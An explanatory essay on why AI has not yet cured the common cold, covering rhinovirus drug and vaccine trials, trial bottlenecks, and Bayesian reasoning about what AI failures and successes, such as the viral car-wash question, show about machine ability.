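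In 2002 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, rejected pleconaril. *Potential Use of Antiviral Agents in Polio Eradication* cites possible interactions with other drugs, including contraceptives, as the main reason. *Fighting Enteroviral Infections to Prevent Type 1 Diabetes* cites the emergence of resistant virus instead. Both may have worried the agency, but most accounts stress safety, and shortening a cold by one day does not justify risking an unplanned pregnancy. Doctors continued to give the drug to children with life-threatening infections by related viruses, because the possible benefit to them was far greater.

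Pleconaril's history weakens the argument that the missing cure counts against AI. Scientists had worked out the structure of a rhinovirus capsid in 1985 and used such structures to design drugs, so they did not need AI to predict its shape. They also had a compound that worked modestly, but they lacked one that was effective and safe enough for millions of people who would soon get better anyway. AI could still help, for example by predicting which molecules will interfere with other medicines, but someone would have to confirm the prediction in people.

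### Treatments in trials in late 2026

No rhinovirus vaccine had been approved by the end of November 2026. Xinhua's *Early trial of "common cold" vaccine candidate shows encouraging signs* (2026) reported in August that no targeted antiviral had been approved either. Doctors can treat the symptoms and wait for the cold to pass. Several candidates are in trials, mostly for people with asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting lung disease in which a cold can cause a dangerous flare-up.

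APL-10456, a vaccine from Imperial College London and Apollo Therapeutics, uses a part of the capsid that varies little between strains. Its developers hope to train T cells, which attack infected cells, to recognise all rhinoviruses. In August, Apollo Therapeutics (2026) announced early results from a phase 1 trial with 144 healthy volunteers. A single dose produced T-cell responses to all three rhinovirus species and no serious side effects. In November, Apollo Therapeutics reported that vaccinated mice had cleared a distantly related strain from their lungs faster than unvaccinated ones.

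None of this shows that the vaccine prevents colds. The phase 1 trial tested safety and immune responses, and a strong response in the blood doesn't always protect the nose. The company plans to begin testing in 2027 whether the vaccine prevents flare-ups in COPD patients. Imperial and Apollo have worked on the vaccine since 2017 and used more than 20 laboratory and animal studies to choose it. Their announcements don't mention using AI to develop it.

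Vapendavir is a pill that binds to the capsid much as pleconaril does. Its developer, Altesa BioSciences (2026), reported results from a *challenge study*, in which researchers deliberately infected COPD patients and began treatment once symptoms appeared. Symptoms cleared after a median of 5 days with vapendavir and 8.5 with placebo. This 3.5-day difference is larger than pleconaril's single day, but the patients were different and the vapendavir figures come from the company.

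A larger phase 2b trial, CARDINAL, is due to enrol 900 COPD patients in the United States and Britain. Altesa BioSciences announced the first patient in May 2026 and was still enrolling in September. Participants receive vapendavir or placebo only after they catch a rhinovirus, so the trial's speed is limited by how often they catch colds. Altesa used computer modelling to suggest how vapendavir acts on rhinovirus species C only after clinical studies had indicated that it does.

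A third candidate, ETH47, is a nasal treatment that makes cells in the airway produce an interferon. *Nasal mRNA ETH47 Lowers Rhinovirus Load in Asthma Challenge Study* (Johnson, 2026) reports that one dose cut the peak amount of virus fortyfold in a study of 50 people with asthma. The effect on symptoms, the study's main measure, was not statistically significant, so judging ETH47 only by the amount of virus would overstate its success. It may still help, since 50 people are too few to reveal a modest benefit.

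AI has had little visible part in developing the vaccine or vapendavir, so the lack of a cure is hardly a case of AI trying and failing. Its role may be growing, as t3n (2026) reports that two AI companies are supporting Intercept, a new non-profit that aims to stop respiratory infections from colds to flu. The potential reward is large. *Induction of neutralising antibodies against conserved rhinovirus capsid protein VP4* cites estimates from the early 2000s that colds cost the American economy $25 billion to $40 billion a year. The more likely a very capable AI would have been to produce a cure by now, the more the lack of one should lower anyone's opinion of AI.

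### Where AI can speed up a new drug

Drug developers usually begin by choosing a *target*, a protein that a drug could block or activate. AI can help them choose by searching scientific papers and genetic data and by predicting the shapes of proteins. In 2021 Google DeepMind released AlphaFold's predicted structures for human proteins. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* attributes AlphaFold's success to an unusually suitable problem. Biologists had spent decades filling a public database with measured structures, the answer always took the same form, and laboratories could check it.

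Once chemists have a target, they look for a molecule that acts on it. Models can propose molecules, estimate how strongly each will bind and rule out many that would be toxic or hard to make. AI probably saves the most time at this step, because a computer can narrow millions of possibilities to a few dozen for chemists to make and test.

Researchers then try the best candidates on cells and animals. AI can suggest which experiments to run, but it can't make cells divide or mice grow faster. Laboratory robots can repeat simple procedures, though they still struggle with delicate work such as handling young mice. Candidates that do well at this stage can also fail in people. WIN 54954, an early relative of pleconaril, was very potent in the laboratory but did not significantly prevent colds in a 1990 trial with 69 volunteers, as *From the “One-Molecule, One-Target, One-Disease” Concept towards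 Looking for Multi-Target Therapeutics* recounts. Marcus cites an analysis in which 92% of drugs that worked in animals had toxicity problems in people. That figure seems too high for toxicity alone, since many drugs fail because they don't work, but few researchers dispute that most candidates fail.

Trials in people usually have three phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs of benefit and a suitable dose, and phase 3 measures benefits and harms in hundreds or thousands of patients. AI can help companies decide which drugs to put into trials, find suitable participants and handle paperwork, but it cannot make patients fall ill, recover or develop side effects sooner.

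Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so that researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. Statistics supports him on this. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients in each group is roughly

*n* ≈ 16σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary between patients, and Δ is the average difference the drug makes. Suppose, for illustration, that the length of a cold has a standard deviation of four days. Detecting a drug that shortens colds by one day would take about 256 patients in each group, but detecting one that shortens them by two days would take only 64. Doubling the benefit cuts the number of patients to a quarter.

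However, making a drug more effective does not reduce the number of people needed to check its safety. If a drug seriously harms one person in a thousand, researchers must give it to about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Doctors might accept that risk for a deadly cancer, but not for a cold. Amodei's argument therefore applies better to severe diseases than to colds, for which a drug may need a large safety trial however well it works.

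After a trial ends, the regulator reviews the results. Software can help prepare and check the documents, and governments can change the rules. Amodei points out that Covid vaccines won approval in nine months and thinks it could have taken about two months. The vaccines show how much faster medicine can move, but governments paid for much of the work, tens of thousands of people volunteered, and the virus spread so quickly that researchers didn't have to wait long for results.

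### How AI-designed drugs have fared

Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for rentosertib and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. In a phase 2a trial in China, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could force out after a deep breath rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the placebo group.

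That is one of the best results so far for a drug in which AI did so much of the early work. But each group had only about 18 patients, 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. A larger, longer trial would have to show that the improvement is real and lasts.

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has gone further. The biotech company Nimbus developed it with software from Schrödinger and later sold it to the drug company Takeda. In December 2025, Takeda reported success in two phase 3 trials and said it would apply for approval. It is less clear whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug, because its designers combined machine learning with heavy use of physics-based simulations. AI's record in drug development will look stronger to enthusiasts who count it than to sceptics who don't.

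AI has produced drugs that do well in trials, but Transformer reported in 2026 that no drug labelled as an AI discovery had reached the market. The label can also overstate AI's role. Some technology enthusiasts hailed a Moderna cancer vaccine as an AI discovery, which Transformer calls a huge stretch. The vaccine's developers did use machine learning, but most large-scale biomedical research does, and the laboratory work began years before ChatGPT.

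### What faster discovery can save

A *bottleneck* is a step that sets the overall pace of a process however fast the other steps become. A simple formula shows how trials can be one:

*T′* = *d*/*s* + *t*

Here *d* is the time that discovery takes now, *s* is how many times faster AI makes it, *t* is the time for trials and approval, and *T′* is the new total. Suppose, for illustration, that discovery takes four years and trials and approval take eight, though real projects vary widely. Without AI the total is twelve years. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total falls to 4/10 + 8 = 8.4 years. A hundredfold speed-up gives 8.04 years, and no speed-up of discovery alone can bring the total below eight.

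Making discovery ten times faster therefore saves 3.6 years in this example, while halving the length of trials would save four. Computer engineers know the same relationship as Amdahl's law, which describes the limit on how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up.

The formula describes how long one successful drug takes, not how many drugs succeed. Suppose companies test 100 candidates and ten win approval. If AI helped them choose better candidates and twenty succeeded, patients would have twice as many new drugs after the same eight years. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, tells Transformer that improving a drug's chances does not make it quicker to prove that it works. She is right about each drug, but society would still gain a great deal from twice as many.

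Speed also matters more when researchers can learn from one failure before the next attempt. Pleconaril's developers needed a full set of trials to learn that its interactions with other drugs would be a problem. Progress will be slow even with excellent ideas if researchers must learn mostly from trials, but AI may shorten *t* as well as *d* if they can learn mostly from cells or simulations.

### Is intelligence what medicine lacks?

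Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, used the term "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) argued that no mind could work out how the body ages just by reading everything scientists have published. Researchers would have to run experiments, many of which take months or years. He doubted that simulations could replace these experiments, because a simulation runs faster than reality only by leaving something out. He expected AI to speed up science considerably, but not to solve the major problems immediately.

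Weather models leave out a great deal and still make useful forecasts, because meteorologists know the main equations and have decades of records covering the whole atmosphere. Biologists have nothing as complete for the body. Transformer notes that measuring a cell's contents usually kills it, so nobody can follow the same cell through an entire illness. A model of the body could omit something vital without anyone noticing until a trial failed.

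In the summary of the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, the physician Emilia Javorsky argues more broadly that complex biology, poor data and bad incentives hold back cures more than a lack of intelligence does. The institute is a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. Marcus repeats two of her examples. New antibiotics make little money because doctors must use them sparingly to avoid resistance. The cancer drug tanespimycin was hard to make and had little time left on its patent, so further investment was difficult to justify. Smarter machines would not by themselves make such drugs profitable.

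Amodei accepts much of this. His essay lists limits on intelligence, including the speed of experiments, missing data, the complexity of living things and human rules. Like Kelly, he cites physicists who cannot settle their theories without data from particle accelerators. But he differs over what happens later, because he expects AI to act as a "virtual biologist" that directs experiments and invents new methods, rather than just analysing old data. A better laboratory model, for example, could replace some animal experiments and eventually reduce the need for trials in people.

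His main evidence is that a few new tools have driven much of biology's progress. He guesses that about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of that progress, and that powerful AI could make such discoveries ten times as often. One of his examples is CRISPR, a gene-editing method based on a defence system in bacteria. He says scientists had known about that system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool, so cleverer researchers might have done it sooner.

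The CRISPR example is less convincing than it looks. Biologists knew of the repeated sequences in the 1980s, but experiments didn't show that they helped bacteria fight viruses until 2007. Much of the delay came before anyone knew what CRISPR was for, and finding out took laboratory work as well as insight. Even so, gene editing followed fairly soon after those experiments, which supports Amodei's view that a good idea can be developed quickly once the basic facts are known.

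Amodei's prediction, mentioned earlier, of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten follows from his guess about discoveries. He expects that progress to include reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, which would presumably cover colds. But he starts counting only once AI is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and can run millions of copies of itself. He also thinks a very effective drug could go through trials in about a year. With a *t* of one year and a tenfold speed-up of discovery, the illustrative total would fall from twelve years to 1.4. Amodei and his critics therefore disagree mainly about how short *t* can become.

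Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objects that he seems to assume AI will remain only a little smarter than the best people for years. If machines became much smarter, they might find ways around limits that now look fixed. Amodei argues that extra intelligence brings smaller and smaller gains once other things hold progress back. The commenter could be right, but nobody has shown how a far more intelligent machine would learn a drug's long-term effects without waiting for them.

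There is a similar argument about cancer. In *Why hasn't AI cured cancer?*, the journalist Piper (2026) asks how powerful AI must become before it starts to help with science. She finds obvious gains in coding and data analysis, but recalls that one widely shared paper on AI's benefits to research was a fraud. Its author, an MIT student, had claimed that scientists with an AI tool discovered 44% more materials. Amodei himself wrote in 2026 that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world.

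Marcus agrees with Javorsky that an algorithm alone won't cure cancer, but thinks she underestimates how much a better one would matter. He quotes David Ricks, the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, who said that general AI models were not particularly good at biology or chemistry questions because they had learned human language. Ricks's criticism applies to language models but not to AlphaFold, which learned from protein structures. If Marcus is right, today's general systems need to get better at biology, and even excellent ones would still need experiments.

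Trials might be shorter if regulators accepted early signs of success, such as a change in a patient's blood, instead of waiting to see who survives. Amodei and Teslo both want better measures of this kind. AI could help find them, but researchers would first need data from ordinary trials to show that an early sign predicts what happens to patients. ETH47 illustrates the danger of relying on an early sign too soon, because it greatly reduced the virus without a clear effect on symptoms.

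Foxman's nose in a dish is the kind of method Amodei's case depends on. Researchers can use it to watch an infection cell by cell and try many drugs without infecting anyone. In the dish, rupintrivir was particularly good at suppressing the harmful immune response, although it had already failed against rhinovirus infections in patients. The researchers think it might still help vulnerable people, such as those with COPD, but they would need a trial to find out.

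## What can one failure or one success show about a machine's ability?

A failure is evidence that a machine is limited only to the extent that a limited machine would be more likely to fail than a very capable one. The same comparison applies to successes. Similarly, a symptom helps a doctor identify an illness only if it is much more common with that illness than with others. A cough is little help in telling winter illnesses apart, because most of them cause one.

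### How far an observation should move an opinion

*Bayes' rule*, a basic result in probability theory, gives the size of the change. In its odds form, it is

new odds = old odds × *P*(*E* | limited) / *P*(*E* | capable)

Here *E* is the observation, and *P*(*E* | limited) is the probability of observing it if AI is limited. The odds are the probability that AI is limited divided by the probability that it is very capable. The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as probable the observation is if AI is limited as it is if AI is very capable. If the ratio equals 1, the observation leaves the odds unchanged.

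Here, a "very capable" AI can do most desk work as well as a competent professional, and a "limited" one cannot. No AI system has cured the common cold, but because of the bottlenecks in medicine, even a very capable one would probably not have done so by now. As an illustration, the probability of no cure by now might be 0.98 if AI is very capable and 0.999 if it is limited. The likelihood ratio is then 0.999/0.98, or about 1.02, so the lack of a cure raises the odds that AI is limited by about 2%. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely would go from 50% to about 50.5% confident that AI is limited.

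Suppose a system fails a desk task that almost any adult can do, such as putting a short list of names in alphabetical order. A very capable system might still slip occasionally, so we could assume the failure has a probability of 0.05 if AI is very capable and 0.6 if it is limited. The failure is then 12 times as likely if AI is limited, and the same person's confidence that it is limited would rise from 50% to about 92%. Failing to alphabetize a list matters much less than failing to cure a disease, but it is far better evidence about the machine's ability.

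These figures also fix the value of a success, because the probabilities of failing and succeeding must add up to one.

| Observation | Probability if very capable | Probability if limited | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI cure for the cold | 0.98 | 0.999 | 1.02 times, towards "limited" |
| An AI cure for the cold | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 times, towards "very capable" |
| Failure on the easy desk task | 0.05 | 0.6 | 12 times, towards "limited" |
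| Success on the easy desk task | 0.95 | 0.4 | 2.4 times, towards "very capable" |

An AI cure for colds would therefore be strong evidence of great ability, even though its absence shows almost nothing.

Sceptics could reject the figure of 0.98. If a very capable AI had an even chance of curing colds by now, the lack of a cure would roughly double the odds that AI is limited. But sceptics would have to explain how such an AI could have got a drug through years of trials in the time available. The strength of the evidence also depends on which hypotheses are compared. If a company claimed that its AI could already cure most infections, the lack of a cure for colds would be strong evidence against that claim.

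Likelihood ratios multiply when observations are independent. Two failures on unrelated easy tasks, each with a ratio of 12, would together change the odds by a factor of 144. A thousand screenshots of the same wrong answer to the same question are not independent, so they are much closer to one observation than to a thousand.

### Four conditions for a telling failure

A failure is strong evidence that a machine lacks an ability only if a very capable system would rarely fail in the same way. A very capable system might well fail too if people can't do the task either, if the machine lacked information or tools that people had, if something outside the machine stood in the way, or if someone picked the example out of many trials.

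AI's failure to cure the common cold is very weak evidence about its ability, since no person has found a cure either and trials take years no matter who or what designs the drug. A chatbot without access to current measurements cannot predict whether it will rain tomorrow, but neither could a meteorologist without them.

A question that spread online in February 2026 comes much closer to meeting the conditions. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that a Mastodon user called Kevin told four AI assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would have left the car at home. The assistants needed only the question and common knowledge to answer correctly, and nothing external prevented them from doing so.

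People sometimes get the question wrong. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) reports that only 71.5% of 10,000 people chose driving, far fewer than Wunderlich had expected. His employer, Opper, sells access to AI models, and the polling company Rapidata collected the answers. Many respondents probably tapped a button without thinking. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained volunteers answered similar questions correctly 96.5% of the time, although the researchers kept only questions on which the volunteers largely agreed.

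The likelihood ratio depends heavily on the human baseline. If a very capable system failed as often as Wunderlich's respondents did, the probability of failure under "very capable" would be 0.285 instead of 0.05. With 0.6 for a limited system, the ratio would fall from 12 to about 2. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word for judging other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. Critics make this mistake when they assume that no person would suggest walking.

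### Examples picked from many trials

Suppose that a system fails 1% of easy tasks and somebody tries 200 of them. If the failures are independent, the probability of seeing at least one is

1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.87

A system that fails 1% of easy tasks has about an 87% chance of failing at least once in 200 tries, and a much worse system, which fails 30%, is practically certain to. If a person tries 200 tasks and shares only a failure, without saying how many tries it took, the likelihood ratio between the worse system and the better one is about 1/0.87, or 1.15. If the person had chosen a single task at random and the system had failed it, the ratio would have been 0.30/0.01, or 30. Millions of people use chatbots, so they would have plenty of absurd answers to share even if the systems failed far less than 1% of the time.

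Someone who sees a screenshot can rarely find out how many tries came before it, but can often ask the question again. Wunderlich put the car-wash question to 53 language models, and 42 wrongly chose walking. He then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time, and 15 were right sometimes, including GLM-4.7, which had failed at first but got six of the next ten right. The other 33 were never right, so for most of the models the failure was not a fluke.

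But all those answers concern a single question, which became famous because chatbots got it wrong. To find out how widespread the weakness is, researchers have to try other questions, and how they choose them affects the result. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 1,145 requests that surround an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, with distracting numbers. The best model spotted the problem and declined to go along with the plan in 54.8% of cases, and eight models did so in less than 30%. The researchers had rewritten requests that a strong model handled too easily and kept versions that caused failures. They acknowledge that the collection exposes weaknesses but does not estimate how often they occur in everyday use.

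Li and colleagues, by contrast, chose the 100 scenarios in their main test before showing any to a model. Each had an unstated condition, like the need to bring the car. Claude Opus 4.6 took the condition into account every time, although it had avoided only 44.5% of the traps in the collection by Wu and colleagues. GPT-5.4 scored 92% on Li's test and 41.2% on Wu's. The way the scenarios were selected is probably not the only reason for the gap, because choosing between two options is easier than objecting to a plan that the user has already made. Still, someone who saw only the Li result would judge the same model very differently from someone who saw only the Wu result.

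### Knowing and doing

A system can also fail at something it knows how to do. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) explains this with a distinction from linguistics. *Competence* is what a system knows, and *performance* is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. Apparently they expect unsupported objects to fall, and they drop toys because they have poor control of their hands.

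Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: give the machine human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or adapt the task to each. In one of his examples, image-recognition networks confidently labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The networks could answer only from a fixed list of labels. When researchers made people choose from the same kind of list, people chose the networks' labels more often than chance would predict. At least some of the strangeness came from the restricted choice of answers, not from how the networks processed the images.

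A fair comparison can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees cannot make the sounds of English, so researchers taught one chimpanzee sign language instead, and he still failed to master its grammar. Firestone describes a similar result for machines. Nine image-recognition networks easily learned to tell whether one shape enclosed another, but did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly better than chance after a million. Poor eyesight, a restricted choice of answers or an unsuitable task could not explain this failure. The result applies to the image networks of that time, not to every later system.

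A language model's performance depends heavily on *elicitation*, the prompts, tools and settings people use to get the best out of it. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the car-wash question. When the prompt contained only a framework for reasoning through a problem, the model answered correctly in 20 out of 20 tries, and then in 100 out of 100. When the same framework was part of a larger prompt from a working product, the model was right in 0 of 20 tries with one such prompt and 6 of 20 with another. Someone who saw only the results from the first of these larger prompts might have concluded that the model could not solve the problem.

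Wu and colleagues likewise attribute their models' mistakes to elicitation rather than a lack of competence. When they removed the misleading framing, the models could often produce the common-sense fact they had failed to act on. However, this check covered cases where a model had noticed the problem and gone along with the plan anyway, so it is weaker evidence about cases where the model noticed nothing.

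Whether a model lacks knowledge or fails to use it matters more to a developer than to a user. If the model has the knowledge, a developer may be able to bring it out with better instructions, as Wu and colleagues did for much of the gap, but a user who asks in the ordinary way still gets the wrong answer. Even when GLM-5.1 had recognised the problem, it went along with the impossible plan in 86.2% of those cases.

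### Are absurd answers worth anything as evidence?

Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, wants researchers to stop presenting "stupid AI answers" as examples of failure. His examples include advice to eat at least one small rock a day and to glue cheese to a pizza. Sarkar argues that people who ask how many rocks to eat already know the answer and want something funny to talk about. In his view, the absurd reply is correct for their purpose because a sensible one would disappoint them. Google, whose search tool recommended the rocks, said practically no one had asked the question before screenshots of the answer spread.

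Sarkar also has practical objections to silly examples. They take up space in papers and talks that researchers could have given to real harms, and they make the serious cases beside them look frivolous. He thinks there are better ways to find faults, such as *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

Sarkar is right that these examples are a poor sample, but wrong that the purpose of the question turns the answer into a success. A capable system is just as likely to recommend eating rocks whatever the asker's motive, so the motive doesn't change the likelihood ratio. It does affect which examples become famous, because people share the questions that reliably make chatbots look foolish. It also affects how much harm the answers do. Sarkar accepts that they could mislead people who miss the joke, and someone whose cheese keeps sliding off their pizza might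 ask about it seriously.

A pattern of failures on simple questions can also reveal a weakness that a single joke cannot. Li and colleagues varied the distance in the car-wash question from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven models whose internal probabilities they could measure. As a control, they did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. In every model, the preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way on both trips. The need to bring the car increased the preference for driving somewhat at every distance, when it should have ruled out walking altogether. Six of the seven models recommended walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving only at a distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

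They also tested 14 models on a broader set of questions with hidden conditions. The models averaged 61.5% when the condition was that an object had to be at the destination, compared with 82% to 93% for other kinds of condition. The viral joke had therefore exposed a particular weakness rather than a general lack of common sense. A chatbot that makes similar errors could send someone to a nearby pharmacy that cannot fill their prescription. People who rely on a chatbot for practical advice need to know about this weakness, even if the chatbot is excellent at mathematics.

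### What a success can show

Successes need the same scrutiny as failures. Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicted storm tracks better than professional forecasters did at most lead times, but its developers built it for that task alone. A model that could only forecast weather could have done just as well as one with general ability, so the likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses is about 1. The model's success is good evidence that machines can learn from weather records, but almost no evidence about whether the same machine could draft a contract.

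The same achievement is stronger evidence of general ability in a person than in a machine. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet points out that nobody is born knowing how to play chess. A strong human player must therefore be good at acquiring skills, and can probably acquire others. A chess program can get its skill from programmers who worked out how to make a machine play chess, so its victories are evidence of their general ability rather than its own.

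A success by a general system is more informative than one by a specialized system, because its developers did not build it for one task. A language model's success on a hard mathematical problem is therefore better evidence of broad ability than an accurate hurricane forecast, even if a mathematician guided the model. But here too, developers may announce only the successes, and a system that can solve 1% of hard problems has an 87% chance of solving at least one of 200. Anthropic did disclose that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026.

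A verified proof is still valid even if it was selected from many results. One such success shows that a system is capable, though not that it is reliable, while one failure does not show that it is incapable.

A right answer to a question with only two options is weaker evidence of ability, because a system can reach it by luck or bad reasoning. When Wunderlich first asked Perplexity's Sonar whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, it correctly said to drive. It argued that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving that distance. When he repeated the question ten times, it gave much the same argument but recommended walking every time.

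A model that always recommends driving may simply favour the more cautious option, without having noticed that the car has to be there. Li and colleagues therefore paired each of their 100 scenarios with a nearly identical one in which the hidden condition no longer applied, for example by replacing a couch with a lamp that a person could carry. Claude Opus 4.6 had taken every real condition into account, but it also acted as if the condition applied in 18% of the trials where it didn't. Human raters did so in about 10%. When the researchers scored both halves of each pair, Claude fell from first to fourth among the ten models.

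### When a solved task stops counting

A task can also stop counting as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, which is known as the *AI effect*. The writer Pamela McCorduck, whom Chollet quotes, observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something like play good checkers, critics replied, "that's not thinking". Tesler, in *CV*, gives the original wording of his remark, from about 1970, as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." The popular version misquotes him by replacing "intelligence" with "AI". Tesler was describing people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence and so have a reason not to credit a machine with any.

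Chess is the standard example. According to *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, humanity's image of itself as uniquely or supremely intelligent was apparently at stake when the world champion Garry Kasparov played IBM's computer Deep Blue. Deep Blue won their 1997 match, but Kasparov later wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way that a programmable alarm clock is.

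There were good reasons to think that chess had been the wrong test, even though Kasparov had an obvious motive for changing the standard. Researchers used to argue that serious progress in such a complex game would produce techniques for solving real-world problems, but according to *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), it did not. Deep Blue won largely by searching enormous numbers of positions with hardware designed for chess. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, compared computer chess to a version of genetics in which scientists had concentrated on breeding fruit flies for racing. According to *Artificial Intelligence Quotations*, he concluded that they would have learned some science but would mainly have very fast fruit flies.

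The table of likelihood ratios helps distinguish critics who move the goalposts from critics who have learned something about the test. If losing at chess counts against machines, winning must count in their favour, at least a little, so critics who count only the defeats are moving the goalposts. Critics who have learned that a machine can play superb chess without general ability should revise the weight they give to both wins and losses. In 1989, for example, Kasparov easily beat Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue. Anyone who considers Deep Blue's later victory poor evidence of general intelligence should also consider Deep Thought's defeat poor evidence against it.

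The car-wash question may also lose its value as a test because it is now famous. Developers can train a model to answer it, so a limited model could pass. A critic who replaces it with an unpublished question of the same kind is still testing the same weakness, and should give the machine credit if it passes.

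## Why do popular impressions run too high and too low?

When a machine does something, people usually draw the conclusions they would draw about a person who did the same thing. Such conclusions are fairly reliable for people because human abilities tend to go together. The roboticist Brooks (2017), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, describes asking a stranger in a foreign city for directions. If the answer is sensible, we assume that the stranger can also tell us how to pay for the bus. If an assistant in a hardware shop sends us to the wrong aisle, we ask somebody else about the next item on our list.

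People judge machines as they judge other people because they have little else to compare them with. *Position* (2024), a paper urging researchers to stop making unscientific claims about general AI, cites psychological research showing that people use what they know about humans to guess how unfamiliar agents will behave. Experts do this too. Chatbots' fluent answers encourage the habit, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that decades of science fiction about near-human machines have strengthened it.

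### Easy mistakes and hard successes

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit *human projection*. In their model, people estimate how hard a task is for a machine as

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the machine

where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (complete projection). Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of people fail a task and a machine fails it 20% of the time. Someone with a λ of 0.5 would expect the machine to fail half the time.

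To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and gave them to adults online. They defined a question's difficulty as the percentage of people who got it wrong. In August 2023 they put the same questions to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the adults. But it failed roughly a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, so a question's difficulty for people barely helped predict whether ChatGPT would get it right.

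They then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's chance of answering particular questions correctly. On average, participants expected about 90% on the questions people find easiest and 65% on the hardest. Their average across all questions was 80%, close to ChatGPT's real score, but they overrated it on the easy questions and underrated it on the hard ones.

A separate group of 222 predicted how a randomly chosen person would do. As difficulty rose, their expectations fell about twice as steeply as those of participants judging ChatGPT. This difference may come largely from a belief that machines are good at mathematics, rather than from people projecting human difficulty less strongly onto machines. Among the participants who were most optimistic about other people, expectations fell at almost the same rate as among those judging ChatGPT.

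In the next part of the experiment, participants predicted how ChatGPT would do on one hard question, saw how it had done on another, and then revised their prediction. A success raised their expectations more if people found the other question hard, and a failure lowered them more if people found it easy. Dreyfuss and Raux estimate that a success on one of the hardest questions raised expectations about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest. The gap for failures was only about 5 points.

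These reactions were understandable, because participants could not have known that ChatGPT's difficulties were different from their own. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and current models would do much better on school mathematics, but the experiment mainly measured people's reactions.

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested the idea outside the laboratory with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents some of its real mistakes. All the wrong answers were equally useless, but some were more like mistakes a person might make. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install one is an understandable misreading, while advice on brands of baby food is bizarre. Among parents who saw the understandable mistakes, 49% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to ordinary articles, compared with only 39% of those who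 saw the bizarre ones. Dewey is usually accurate, so some parents turned down a good tool because its mistakes looked strange.

### Predicting where a model will succeed

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) covered a much wider range of subjects, with 79 tasks in fields from law to arithmetic. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change people's estimates, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs likely to change them.

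A more capable model can be less useful if people misjudge where it will succeed. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that never make arithmetic mistakes. One can do nothing else, and its user gives it only arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Its user reasonably concludes that it is good at all mathematics, gives it single-variable problems, and gets wrong answers.

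To see whether real models have this problem, they compared the answers of eight models with people's expectations. The score for each question was

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, *b* is the person's confidence that it will be right, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. A higher α suits users who need to avoid mistakes. With an α of 1, a user should rely on the model when at least 50% confident, and with an α of 99, only when at least 99% confident. The researchers then rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1.

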